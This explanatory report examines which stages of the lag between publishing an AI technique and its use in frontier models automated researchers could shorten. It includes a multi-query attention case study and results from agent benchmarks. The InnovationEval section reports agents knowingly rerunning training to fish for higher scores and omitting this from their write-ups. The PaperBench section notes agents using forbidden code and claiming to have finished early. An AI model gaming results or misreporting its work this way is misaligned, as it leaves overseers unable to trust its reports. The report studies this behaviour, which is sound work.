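# Which parts of the delay in adopting new AI techniques automated researchers could shorten

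## The six stages between a published technique and a frontier model

The few laboratories that build the most capable large language models improve them partly by adopting techniques that others have published, such as a new layer design, a new rule for updating the network during training, or a better way of filtering data. They seldom do so immediately. Adoption lag is the time from a technique's first publication to its use in a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given date. The capability needed to qualify keeps rising, and *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) described the definition of a frontier model as shifting.

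AI systems now do some of the work involved in this delay. An agent is an AI system that writes code, runs programs and acts on the results over many steps, and an automated AI researcher is one that does AI research tasks with little human help. Automated researchers would remove most of the adoption lag if people spend most of it reading papers and writing code, but much less if a laboratory spends most of it waiting for a test to finish or for the next big training run to begin. Splitting the lag into stages lets us ask how much these systems could shorten each one.

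### One change, followed from paper to model

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and contain attention layers, where each token draws information from every earlier token. Attention therefore takes a lot of computation in long texts. Suppose a university group publishes an attention layer in which each token skips most of the earlier ones, and reports that a small model using it performs just as well with half the computation.

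**Awareness** is the stage in which a laboratory notices the technique and judges it worth trying. Noticing takes an afternoon, but the judgement is harder because many papers report similar gains and a laboratory can test only some of them. Hugging Face, which trains and hosts open models, advises teams in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) to skip any modification unless it clearly serves their use case or improves training. AI systems may help with this judgement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

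**Reimplementation** means writing working code from the paper's description. The researchers may not have released their code, or may have written it for a model unlike the laboratory's own, and the paper will leave out details such as the starting values of a new layer's parameters.

**Integration engineering** makes the technique work with the laboratory's existing model, hardware and training software. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the software splits it across many, and a new attention layer changes what each chip must compute and send to the others. Even the core of TorchTitan, a deliberately compact training framework, has 7,000 lines of code, and the core of the widely used Megatron-LM has 93,000, according to figures Hugging Face reproduces. Mistakes can be hard to notice. Hugging Face's team found a bug in how layers were split across chips that harmed training without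 an obvious symptom.

**Small-scale validation** tests a technique on small models, which takes little compute. The basic test is an ablation, which changes one component and holds the rest fixed. Hugging Face accepts a change if it improves the capabilities the team cares about, or if it brings another benefit, such as lower memory use, without reducing performance too much. The team then adds the change to the baseline and tests the next one against it. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the team considered grouped-query attention, in which parts of the layer share stored information to save memory. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the team ran its ablations mainly on a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 45 billion tokens of text, and grouped-query attention matched the standard kind. The final model was trained on 11 trillion tokens, about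 240 times as many.

In **at-scale verification**, the laboratory tests the change on models large enough to show whether the benefit holds and training stays stable, often through a scaling ladder, a series of runs of increasing size. Small tests can mislead in both directions. Hugging Face's team found that promising small ablations sometimes fail to carry over to larger models. Small tests can also lead a laboratory to reject a technique that works only at scale. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, one interviewee pointed out that training on human feedback may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2 and yet work for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

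The remaining stage is **institutional risk aversion**, an organisation's reluctance to include an unproven change in an expensive pretraining run. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Whoever approves the new attention layer risks the whole run for one component, and may reasonably prefer to wait for the next run.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research differently, by kind of activity, into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. It rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each task. This classification describes a researcher's job well but is a poor guide to how long a technique takes to get through a laboratory. Small-scale validation alone involves designing, building, running and analysing, and even if agents write the test code in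 minutes, the test may still take a week to run.

### The longest chain

The stages do not queue up neatly. While some engineers fit the new layer into the main training software, others can already be testing it on small models in simpler code. The lag is therefore the length of the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before, which can be a good deal shorter than the sum of all the stages. These invented figures, in months, show the difference:

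| Stage | Can start after | Researchers' work | Computing or waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | publication | 2 | 0 |
| Reimplementation | awareness | 1 | 0 |
| Integration engineering | reimplementation | 3 | 0 |
| Small-scale validation | reimplementation | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| At-scale verification | integration and small tests | 0 | 3 |
| Institutional risk aversion | at-scale verification | 0 | 3 |

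The stages add up to 14 months, but the lag is 12 because the two months of small-scale validation take place during the three months of integration engineering. Halving the validation time would not shorten the lag.

Teams sometimes have to repeat earlier stages. If the new layer makes training unstable in the largest scaling tests, the team has to return to the code, perhaps for a month, and then spend another three months on the large tests. The total time increases from 12 months to 16, and only one of the four extra months is researchers' work.

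### Speed and number

Automated researchers can help a laboratory by working faster and by working in greater numbers. Working faster shortens even steps that must follow one another, while adding researchers helps only where the steps are independent. For example, twenty agents can write and test twenty variants of the attention layer at the same time, but the second round of variants has to wait for the results of the first.

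Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, illustrates this with a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because people must find, make and test improvements over several rounds. He sees two obstacles to spreading AI research over more workers. First, experiments have serial depth, meaning that some computations need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any single one. Second, researchers have to coordinate to avoid duplicate work, learn from each other's results and fit the pieces together. Copies of one AI system could do some of this better than people, since they can start from the same context and share code and logs without a training period, but they also tend to share the same blind spots.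 Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together, up to a limit that better coordination tools would have to raise. He acknowledges that nobody has measured this limit well.

Thought experiments about automated laboratories usually assume both more researchers and faster ones. Forethought's interviewers asked their five researchers to imagine 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast; *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* has 200,000 copies, each 50 times as fast as a human. Forethought multiplies its two factors to get a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour, but number and speed have different effects. A common way to model crowding is to count *N* researchers working in parallel as only *N* raised to some power below one. If that power were 0.4, fifty times as many researchers would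 be worth about as much as the same researchers working 4.8 times as fast. Speed is probably more valuable than numbers for shortening the adoption lag of a single technique, because so many of the steps are sequential.

In late 2026 laboratories can run many automated researchers, with some gain in speed, but only on a limited range of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports, from the company's own measurements, that its agents carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Reimplementation and much of integration engineering fit that description. People there still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up, so the awareness and final decision stages remain largely theirs. Fortune (2026) describes the company's next target, for March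 2028, as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer engineering gives a first estimate of what faster researchers would save. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits how much extra processors can speed up the whole. The same arithmetic applies to any process in which only one part gets faster:

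S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the adoption lag that is researchers' work, s is how many times faster that work becomes, and S is the resulting speed-up of the whole lag. In the invented example p is one half, because six of the 12 months on the longest chain are researchers' work. If automated researchers do that work ten times as fast, S = 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, and the lag falls from 12 months to 6.6. If they do it instantly, S is 2 and the lag falls to six months, so a tenfold speed-up already saves 5.4 of the six months that could be saved.

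Even those figures are slightly optimistic, because the formula holds for one fixed chain of stages, and speeding up researchers' work can change which chain takes longest. A stage's minimum stage time is the time it would still take if researchers' work were instantaneous. For small-scale validation in the table, this is one and a half months of computing. It adds no delay at first because validation runs alongside integration engineering, which takes longer. Once integration engineering shrinks to almost nothing, the later stages have to wait for validation instead. Instantaneous work then leaves a delay of seven and a half months, and a tenfold speed-up leaves just under eight.

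People disagree sharply about p. In the Forethought interviews, researchers guessed that AI progress in the imagined scenario might be between 2 and 20 times faster. If we treat a 900-fold increase in labour as practically unlimited, Amdahl's law turns those guesses into values of p between 50% and 95%. The sample was tiny, the interviewers found it through their own contacts, and the interviews took place in March 2024, before agents did much research work, so the range is better evidence of disagreement than of the true value.

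Part of the disagreement is about whether p and the non-work share are separate. Better researchers might need fewer experiments, in which case faster thinking would also shorten the computing. The forum comment *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* accepts that choosing experiments very well can make up for some slow steps, but maintains that the slowest step still limits the process. Forethought's interviewees were also split. Asked what would follow if AI researchers ran every experiment at the smallest scale that would work, one estimated a 5% gain and another a tenfold gain. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, raises the opposite possibility that, as AI takes over some research activities, people may keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.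 Then p would include a growing remainder that never speeds up.

Laboratories could also use automated researchers to work on more techniques at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts Amdahl's law with John Gustafson's 1988 observation that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A laboratory might likewise use its agents to prepare forty candidate techniques for the next training run instead of ten. The model would then improve faster even if each technique took as long as before to arrive.

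### Three limits that faster work does not remove

The first six months of the invented lag were researchers' work. The last six come from compute, run cadence and the cost of failure.

Compute here means the computing power a laboratory spends on testing ideas, as opposed to training the final model. Most of Forethought's interviewees said the running time of experiments was the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for machines. Faster coding makes such a backlog longer. Automation would speed up small tests the most, since they often take longer to write than to run, and the large runs of at-scale verification the least. OpenAI likewise expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

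Run cadence is how often a laboratory starts a new large training run. Hugging Face contrasts teams that train one model a year with teams that train one a quarter, and recommends a new model every two or three months, though its advice is for small teams. A technique that is ready between starts must wait for the next run. Suppose the laboratory in the example starts runs 6, 12 and 18 months after the paper appears. At the original pace, the new attention layer is ready in month 9 and enters the month 12 run. Researchers who work twice as fast have it ready about a week after the month 6 run starts, so it still enters in month 12, which saves no time. Researchers who work ten times as fast have it ready before month 5, in time for the month 6 run, which saves six months. The benefit of speed therefore comes in jumps, which Amdahl's formula doesn't capture because it counts the wait as a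 fixed three months. The schedule can also lengthen the delay from a setback. At the original pace, the failed large test described earlier would add four months, so the layer would miss the month 12 run and wait until month 18.

Institutional risk aversion comes from how much a laboratory can lose when a training run fails. Hugging Face's team restarted SmolLM3's training run after 1 trillion of its 11 trillion tokens. For a small open model, that is an expensive nuisance. Losing the same fraction of a frontier model's run would waste far more computing and could put the laboratory behind its competitors. Automated researchers can make such a failure less likely by looking harder for bugs and designing better tests, but a failed run would do as much damage as before, and the most convincing tests are themselves large runs that need compute. It is hard to say how much less cautious a laboratory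 would be with better evidence, because outsiders learn little about the risks it refuses to take.

### What the record leaves out

Closed laboratories rarely disclose which techniques they use, which weakens nearly all the evidence about adoption lag. When the Falcon team surveyed the field in 2023, it had to use a separate method for what it called "undocumented models". Toner and colleagues found a similar problem with evidence on how far AI has automated AI research, which depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases from companies. A closed model may have used a technique a year before the first open model did, in which case the public record overstates the lag. Or a laboratory may have found the technique itself before it was published and kept quiet, in which case counting from the publication date understates the lag. Because closed laboratories disclose so little, most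 of the usable cases come from open models, which the Falcon team estimated in 2023 trailed closed ones by about 18 months in pretraining compute.

The second weakness is survivorship bias, because people write histories of techniques that succeeded. Hugging Face concedes that published reports on training "only show what worked". Besides distorting the average delay, this hides part of the reason for it. Before a technique became standard, laboratories had to sort through many others with similar claims, most of which nobody now remembers, and this took up part of the delay. In hindsight, the delay looks like a failure to notice something obvious, and an automated researcher with today's knowledge would surely have moved faster. A fair estimate of what automation could save would have to include the time laboratories spend testing techniques that fail.

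## Why multi-query attention waited years to be adopted

When a good idea goes unused for years, an obvious explanation is that laboratories had not noticed it. Multi-query attention looks like such a case. It is a small change to the attention layer that lets a trained model produce text much faster, and Google published it in November 2019. Google used it in PaLM, one of the largest language models of its day, in April 2022, 29 months later. Meta used a variant in its Llama models in July 2023, 44 months after the original paper.

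### Keys, values and the cache

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares that token's query with the key of every earlier token, turns the results into weights, and adds up the earlier tokens' values using those weights. It does this in several parallel copies, called heads. In the standard design, multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values.

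A trained model writes one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing them, the software stores them in memory, in the key-value cache. The chip has to read the whole cache for every token it produces, but it does little arithmetic with what it reads. Chips can do arithmetic up to a hundred times faster than they can fetch numbers from memory, so memory reads limit how fast the model writes.

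Noam Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, proposed that the heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values. With *h* heads, the cache shrinks by a factor of *h*. Its size is

cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 covers keys and values. The smallest Llama 3 model has 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 4,096, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which gives 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, a conversation of 8,192 tokens needs this much memory:

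| Design | Key-value heads | Cache per token | Cache for 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 32 | 512 KB | 4 GB |
| Grouped-query (Llama 3's choice) | 8 | 128 KB | 1 GB |
| Multi-query | 1 | 16 KB | 0.125 GB |

The chip reads about 2,000 GB of cache to add a 500-token answer to that conversation under the standard design, and about 60 GB under multi-query attention.

Shazeer described the problem as a ratio of memory reads to arithmetic. For texts of length *n*, a model of width *d* and *b* texts processed together, the ratio grows as *n/d* + 1/*b*. Processing more texts together shrinks 1/*b* but not *n/d*, which grows as texts get longer. Sharing the keys and values across heads divides *n/d* by the number of heads and adds only a small 1/*d*.

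Multi-query attention barely speeds up training, because the training software has the whole text in advance and can process all the tokens together, reading each key once for many queries. In Shazeer's tests, a training step took 425 milliseconds with multi-query attention and 433 without it.

### From a translation model to Llama 2

Shazeer's main test was English-to-German translation with a model of 211 million parameters. He widened other layers so that the multi-query and standard versions had the same number of parameters. With multi-query attention, the score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 26.7 to 26.5, while the time to produce each token fell twelvefold, from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Multi-query attention also made a small language model slightly worse at predicting text.

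Other laboratories could have checked this with little compute or effort. Each translation model took about two hours to train on 32 processor cores, and the code change amounts to deleting the letter that indexes heads wherever it applies to keys and values. Reimplementing the technique and running a first small test would have taken days, so these steps cannot account for a lag of years.

*Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue, dates the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM to April 2022 and lists multi-query attention among its features. In *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022) calculated that with standard attention, a model with over 500 billion parameters would need a 3-terabyte cache to process 512 texts of 2,048 tokens each. That is three times the memory its parameters take up.

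The next step was a compromise. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, divided the heads into groups and gave each group its own shared keys and values. One group is multi-query attention, and as many groups as heads is the standard design. They also showed how to convert an existing model: average the key and value heads within each group, then continue pretraining for 5% of the original steps. They tried this on T5 XXL, an older Google model:

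| Version of T5 XXL | Seconds per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| Multi-query, converted | 0.24 | 46.6 |
| Grouped-query with 8 groups, converted | 0.28 | 47.1 |

The conversion took roughly 600 chip-days. Ainslie and colleagues lacked the compute to train a grouped model of that size from scratch, so they do not know whether conversion produces a worse model than that would.

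Two months later Meta released Llama 2, which used grouped-query attention in the models with 34 and 70 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports a comparison of the three designs in models with 30 billion parameters, each trained on 150 billion tokens. Grouped-query attention roughly matched the standard design on most tasks and beat multi-query attention on average.

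By 2026 grouped-query attention was ordinary enough that *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) built it into the baseline for testing newer changes. Its main rival is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed form of the keys and values. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains that this makes the cache far smaller, but that with DeepSeek's settings attention needs four times as much arithmetic. As with the grouped design, researchers have worked on converting existing models to it, in *Towards Economical Inference* (2025). Most open frontier models in 2026 probably use one of these two designs or a close relative, though finding out which is more common would take a model-by-model count.

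### Overlooked, or not yet needed?

Laboratories may have been slow to adopt multi-query attention because they missed a good paper, or because they had little use for the technique until they began serving large models to many people.

The first explanation fails for Google. Shazeer worked there and co-wrote the PaLM paper, so the company did not need to discover the method in the literature. Meta's case is less clear. Its first LLaMA model, released earlier in 2023, used standard attention even though PaLM had already made multi-query attention well known. But Llama 2 used the grouped variant and came out about two months after the paper describing it. Training the 70-billion-parameter model alone took 1.7 million GPU-hours, or about five weeks on 2,000 GPUs, so Meta's team must have chosen the design around the time the paper appeared, or before.

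The best public evidence for the second explanation comes from Llama 2. The team had working code for the technique and used it in the larger models, but left it out of the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues wrote that the cache becomes a bottleneck in larger models, and that its memory use grows with longer texts and larger batches. A failure to notice the technique cannot explain the difference, because the same people made both choices at the same time. A year later, Llama 3 used the technique in its smallest model too.

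Pope and colleagues' measurements also suggest that the need for multi-query attention arose late. They found that it speeds up generation only slightly when texts are short, because other layers take nearly all the time, and they could not see its advantage in a benchmark with 60 tokens of input and 20 of output. But with 128 texts at once on 64 chips, standard attention ran out of memory at 1,320 tokens per text, while multi-query attention could reach 43,000.

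Shazeer's own result is awkward for this account. He got his twelvefold gain on texts of 128 tokens, with a small model, in 2019. Someone running a translation service could have used that. Lack of need is therefore at best half of the explanation, and the other half is that the original method had drawbacks:

- Ainslie and colleagues trained several T5 models with multi-query attention from scratch. Training suffered frequent spikes in error, and the finished models diverged immediately when the team fine-tuned them on long inputs.
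- The usual way of splitting a model across chips gives each chip some of the heads. If all heads share one set of keys and values, every chip needs a copy, which cancels the memory saving. Pope and colleagues got their 43,000 tokens only after designing a different split, by text instead of by head.
- Meta served its largest models on eight GPUs. Copying one shared set to all eight takes as much memory as eight separate groups, so multi-query attention offered Meta no smaller cache than the grouped design and gave worse results.

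The grouped design removed most of these drawbacks just as demand was rising. Ainslie and colleagues note that an engineer, Markus Rabe, developed it independently and released code in 2023. The two efforts came within months of each other, more than three years after the original paper, which suggests that a shared problem prompted them.

Dated records of laboratories' internal tests would settle whether they adopted multi-query attention late because they didn't need it earlier or because they overlooked it. A test from 2020 marked "not worth it" would point to a lack of need, and no test at all would point to oversight. Without such records, one could compare when laboratories adopted the method. If lack of awareness caused the delay, those with the closest ties to Google's researchers should have adopted it first, whatever they were building. If lack of need did, adoption should have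 followed the length of the texts each laboratory served and the number of its users. Closed laboratories other than Google have published too little for either comparison, so the case that need determined the timing rests mainly on Google and Meta.

### Why ignoring most papers can be rational

Most published improvements disappoint when another team tests them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase at Google. They used the same training settings for every variant and kept either the number of parameters or the amount of computation close to that of the baseline, which had 223 million parameters. They pretrained each variant on web text and tested it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. In a separate test, they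 trained the variants from scratch on translation.

Their main results cover 51 variants, some of them versions of the same idea. Only 15 ended pretraining with a lower error than the baseline, several by tiny margins. Six beat the baseline on both pretraining error and all four tasks: three related activation functions (the simple formulas applied inside each layer), a way of normalising the numbers between layers that takes less computation, and two mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token.

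Narang and colleagues checked whether they had built the other methods badly or tuned them too little. They contacted the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct. They also tried 25 more configurations of the Universal Transformer, which had disappointing results. Two improved on the first attempt, but neither matched the baseline. The successful methods tended to be small changes or methods that researchers had developed in that same codebase, which suggests that many published gains depend on details of the original setup.

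With six successes in 51, a laboratory would run eight or nine tests for each success, and would then still have to integrate the change into a large training system. Zhao and colleagues found a similar rate among 19 newer changes. Two gave a gain that remained significant after strict statistical correction in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and one of those failed to train stably at 3 billion. At these rates, a laboratory can reasonably wait for others to replicate a result. It will adopt some good methods late, but it will avoid using engineers' time and compute on dozens of bad ones.

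However, this kind of filter would have missed multi-query attention. Narang and colleagues did not include it, although Shazeer was a co-author. If they had, it would have appeared to reduce quality slightly with no benefit, because they recorded training speed and quality but not the speed of generating text.

### What agents that read everything would shorten

Agents can read every new paper on the day it appears, but that saves time only if they can also tell which ones are worth testing. Chan and colleagues observed that AI systems sometimes beat experts at picking the better of two ideas, but *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that off-the-shelf models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a tool for retrieving papers. The paper's own system, built for the task, was right 63.6% of the time on a set of only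 35 ideas that recruited researchers had implemented.

Those models are now well out of date. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, to make such forecasts, and the forecasts held up when the researchers reworded the ideas. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, language models picked the better option more often than chance. Beating chance is a modest standard, and choosing between two ideas is easier than finding the few good ones among many.

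If an agent could identify both the successes and the failures among Narang's 51 variants with 64% accuracy, it would recommend about 20 for testing, including roughly four of the six real successes. The laboratory would run 60% fewer tests but miss about two good methods. That tradeoff is worthwhile when tests need a lot of compute, but not when they take two hours each. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) examines whether better forecasts lead agents to choose better experiments on a fixed budget.

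Better forecasts of benchmark scores would not have shortened the delay much. An accurate forecast in 2019 would have been that multi-query attention makes a model slightly worse, but its value depended on how long people's texts would be three years later and how many people would be using the models.

Agents could help more by tracking known methods that are not yet worth using, along with the conditions that would make each one worthwhile. The cache formula above gives one such condition. Whenever a laboratory planned a model for longer texts, an agent could recalculate the memory cost and propose a test the same day. That would shorten the delay between a need arising and someone acting on it, which may have been months for Meta. Agents might also have fixed the method sooner. The grouped design is a simple midpoint between two known designs, and a laboratory with cheap researchers could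 have tried it in 2020, though it would have had little reason to use compute on a problem it did not yet have.

Automated researchers would still have to wait until the method was needed. For multi-query attention, that happened when laboratories built models large enough, and served them to enough people with long enough texts, for the cache to become a major cost. Automated researchers could bring such moments forward, since running thousands of agents with long working histories uses the cache heavily. But attributing all of PaLM's 29 months to the awareness stage would overestimate how much time faster researchers could save. Google already employed the method's inventor, so faster reading would have saved it almost no time.

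## How well agents rebuild published research

Once a laboratory decides to try a technique, someone has to write the code for it. Multi-query attention needed only a small edit, but many techniques require their own data preparation, several linked changes to training and many settings. Reimplementation is the stage of adoption most like ordinary programming, so one would expect agents to save a lot of time here. Researchers have tested this by giving agents papers and grading what they build.

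### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on rebuilding 20 papers that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, had selected for talks or special notice in 2024. The OpenAI team estimated that each would take a human expert at least several days. An agent received the paper, a sheet of clarifications from its authors, a computer with one GPU and up to 12 hours. It could search the web but could not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication. In 10 of 646 runs the agent broke this rule, and the team set those scores to zero. The agent had to deliver its code with a single script that reran the experiments. The team ran the script on a clean machine to separate real results from numbers the agent had typed in.

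The team wrote a grading rubric for each paper with one of its authors, which took weeks per paper. Each rubric is a tree with full replication at the top, the paper's main contributions below it, and narrow pass-or-fail requirements at the tips. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these requirements, each covering whether the code for a component is correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. Each requirement has a weight, and the score at any branch is the weighted average of the scores below it. If a paper makes two contributions with weights of 3 and 1, an agent that scores 50% on the first and 100% on the second gets (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 62.5%. Because agents get partial credit, a score of 20% does not mean that an agent rebuilt one paper in five.

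The best model in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored below 10%. Most of the models stopped early, claiming they had finished or had hit a problem they could not solve. When the team removed the option to stop, o1's score rose to 24.4%, and tripling its time to 36 hours added less than two points.

For comparison, the team recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, doctorates in machine learning, and let them use AI assistants. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1. People made slow progress at first, perhaps because they were still reading. o1 made most of its progress in the first hour and then levelled off, and people overtook it after about 24 hours. The agents' finished scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes out of an allowed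 12 hours, so GPU time was not what limited them.

### Newer scores

Those models are long out of date, and newer scores are patchy. LLM Stats' undated *PaperBench Leaderboard* lists one model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, at 63.5%. That is three times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, but it may come from the easier version of the test, in which the judge grades the code without running it. o1 scored 43.4% on that version in 2025.

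*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also reports that frontier models can now reproduce published research far better than they could two years ago. But reproducing a paper can mean rerunning the original code, which is easier than writing that code from the paper's description.

### Missing details and silent bugs

PaperBench made replication easier than it is in practice by giving agents clarification sheets with some of the details missing from the papers. A laboratory reading a new paper would have to ask the inventors for those details, and only half of the inventors Narang's team contacted replied. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), who built a set of replication tasks for training agents, argue that replication usually exposes such gaps and that filling them takes the same kind of exploration as open-ended research.

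Guessing the settings a paper omits also uses compute. If a paper omits three settings and each has four plausible values, testing every combination takes 64 runs. Starting from a best guess and changing one setting at a time takes ten runs, but can miss values that work only together. An agent can launch these runs without help, which replaces the hours a researcher would have spent puzzling over the paper with hours of waiting for the runs to finish.

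Silent bugs are harder to deal with, because the code runs and produces a plausible number. If a rebuilt technique shows no gain, either the technique does not help or the agent built it wrongly. Most published techniques disappoint, so a laboratory will usually blame the technique. Suppose 12% of techniques work, roughly the rate Narang's team found, and agents build four in five correctly, while a faulty build always hides the gain. After a test that shows no gain, the chance that the technique was good is

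0.12 × 0.2 / (0.12 × 0.2 + 0.88) ≈ 3%

Each rejection looks safe. Yet the laboratory has discarded a fifth of the good techniques, and nobody will notice unless a competitor adopts one.

The best check on a rebuilt technique is to reproduce a number from the paper before moving the technique into the laboratory's own model. For multi-query attention, this would have meant repeating a two-hour translation run. Reading the code is a weaker check, since o1's PaperBench scores for code alone and for the full task had a correlation of only 0.48. A paper's original code is also an imperfect reference, since Starace and colleagues found that such code often had bugs or left out parts of the paper.

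An agent's own report of success is weak evidence. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) warns that an agent told to finish a replication may claim success before it has the evidence. Its remedy is to split the paper being replicated into separate targets and require recorded evidence for each one before the agent can mark it as matched. This works for results small enough to repeat, but once a laboratory puts the technique into its own, much larger model, there is no published number to match.

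### Open questions without a paper to follow

Rebuilding a paper takes different skills from doing the research behind it. To test the research skills separately, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a table of data differs from the kind a model can handle. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and full access to the web. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

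The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed GPU machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to small, hand-picked or artificial data and to conclusions that did not follow from it. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents had AI reviewers to consult,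 and their own reviewing subagents never accepted a draft. Those reviews raised many of the problems the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Each agent left more than half of its model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. The agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly trying different hypotheses, which left little for testing the one it chose. It also ended with a weak negative result.

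Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are publicly sceptical that AI research will soon accelerate on its own. But the faults the reviewers found are specific enough that bias probably does not explain the rejections. The agents' budgets were generous for such tests, although the original researchers had taken months.

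### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval gave agents a narrower task. They had to invent a method for post-training, the phase after pretraining that improves a model's skills and behaviour. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the early results, which Epoch published in October. Epoch compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each received a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 GPU-hours, about 16 days on a machine with eight GPUs.

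GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous estimate, but it seems to have copied earlier methods and made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains outside the task, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents nevertheless reported progress. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that some would score better by chance. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average beat the typical run by about 1.5 points. Transcripts show that both agents knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms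 at length, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

Epoch then tested what happens when a model already knows the answer, which is close to the situation of a laboratory adopting a published technique:

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain, after adjustment |
| Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
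| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised in training | Highest score, from a partial rebuild of SDPO, but short of the original |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised in training | Tried to build SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments |
| Fable 5 | Had the paper's text | Still short of the original |

Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. For adoption lag, the lower rows of this table matter more than the headline figure of 15%.

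### Mostly known methods

In a larger study, *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same preference for known methods. They ran seven models on 36 tasks, three times each, with 2 to 12 hours per attempt. The tasks included developing models, speeding up software, solving puzzles and writing code directly for GPUs. Each task began with a working but deliberately weak solution, and an automatic checker scored the agent's improvements against an expert's.

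The agents were good at making their ideas run. All seven models scored between 0.88 and 0.97 out of 1 on how reliably a change produced a working result. They scored between 0.47 and 0.61 on how quickly they found a strong direction. Both scores were lowest on the GPU tasks, which suggests that agents may also struggle with integration engineering, since it involves some of the same low-level work.

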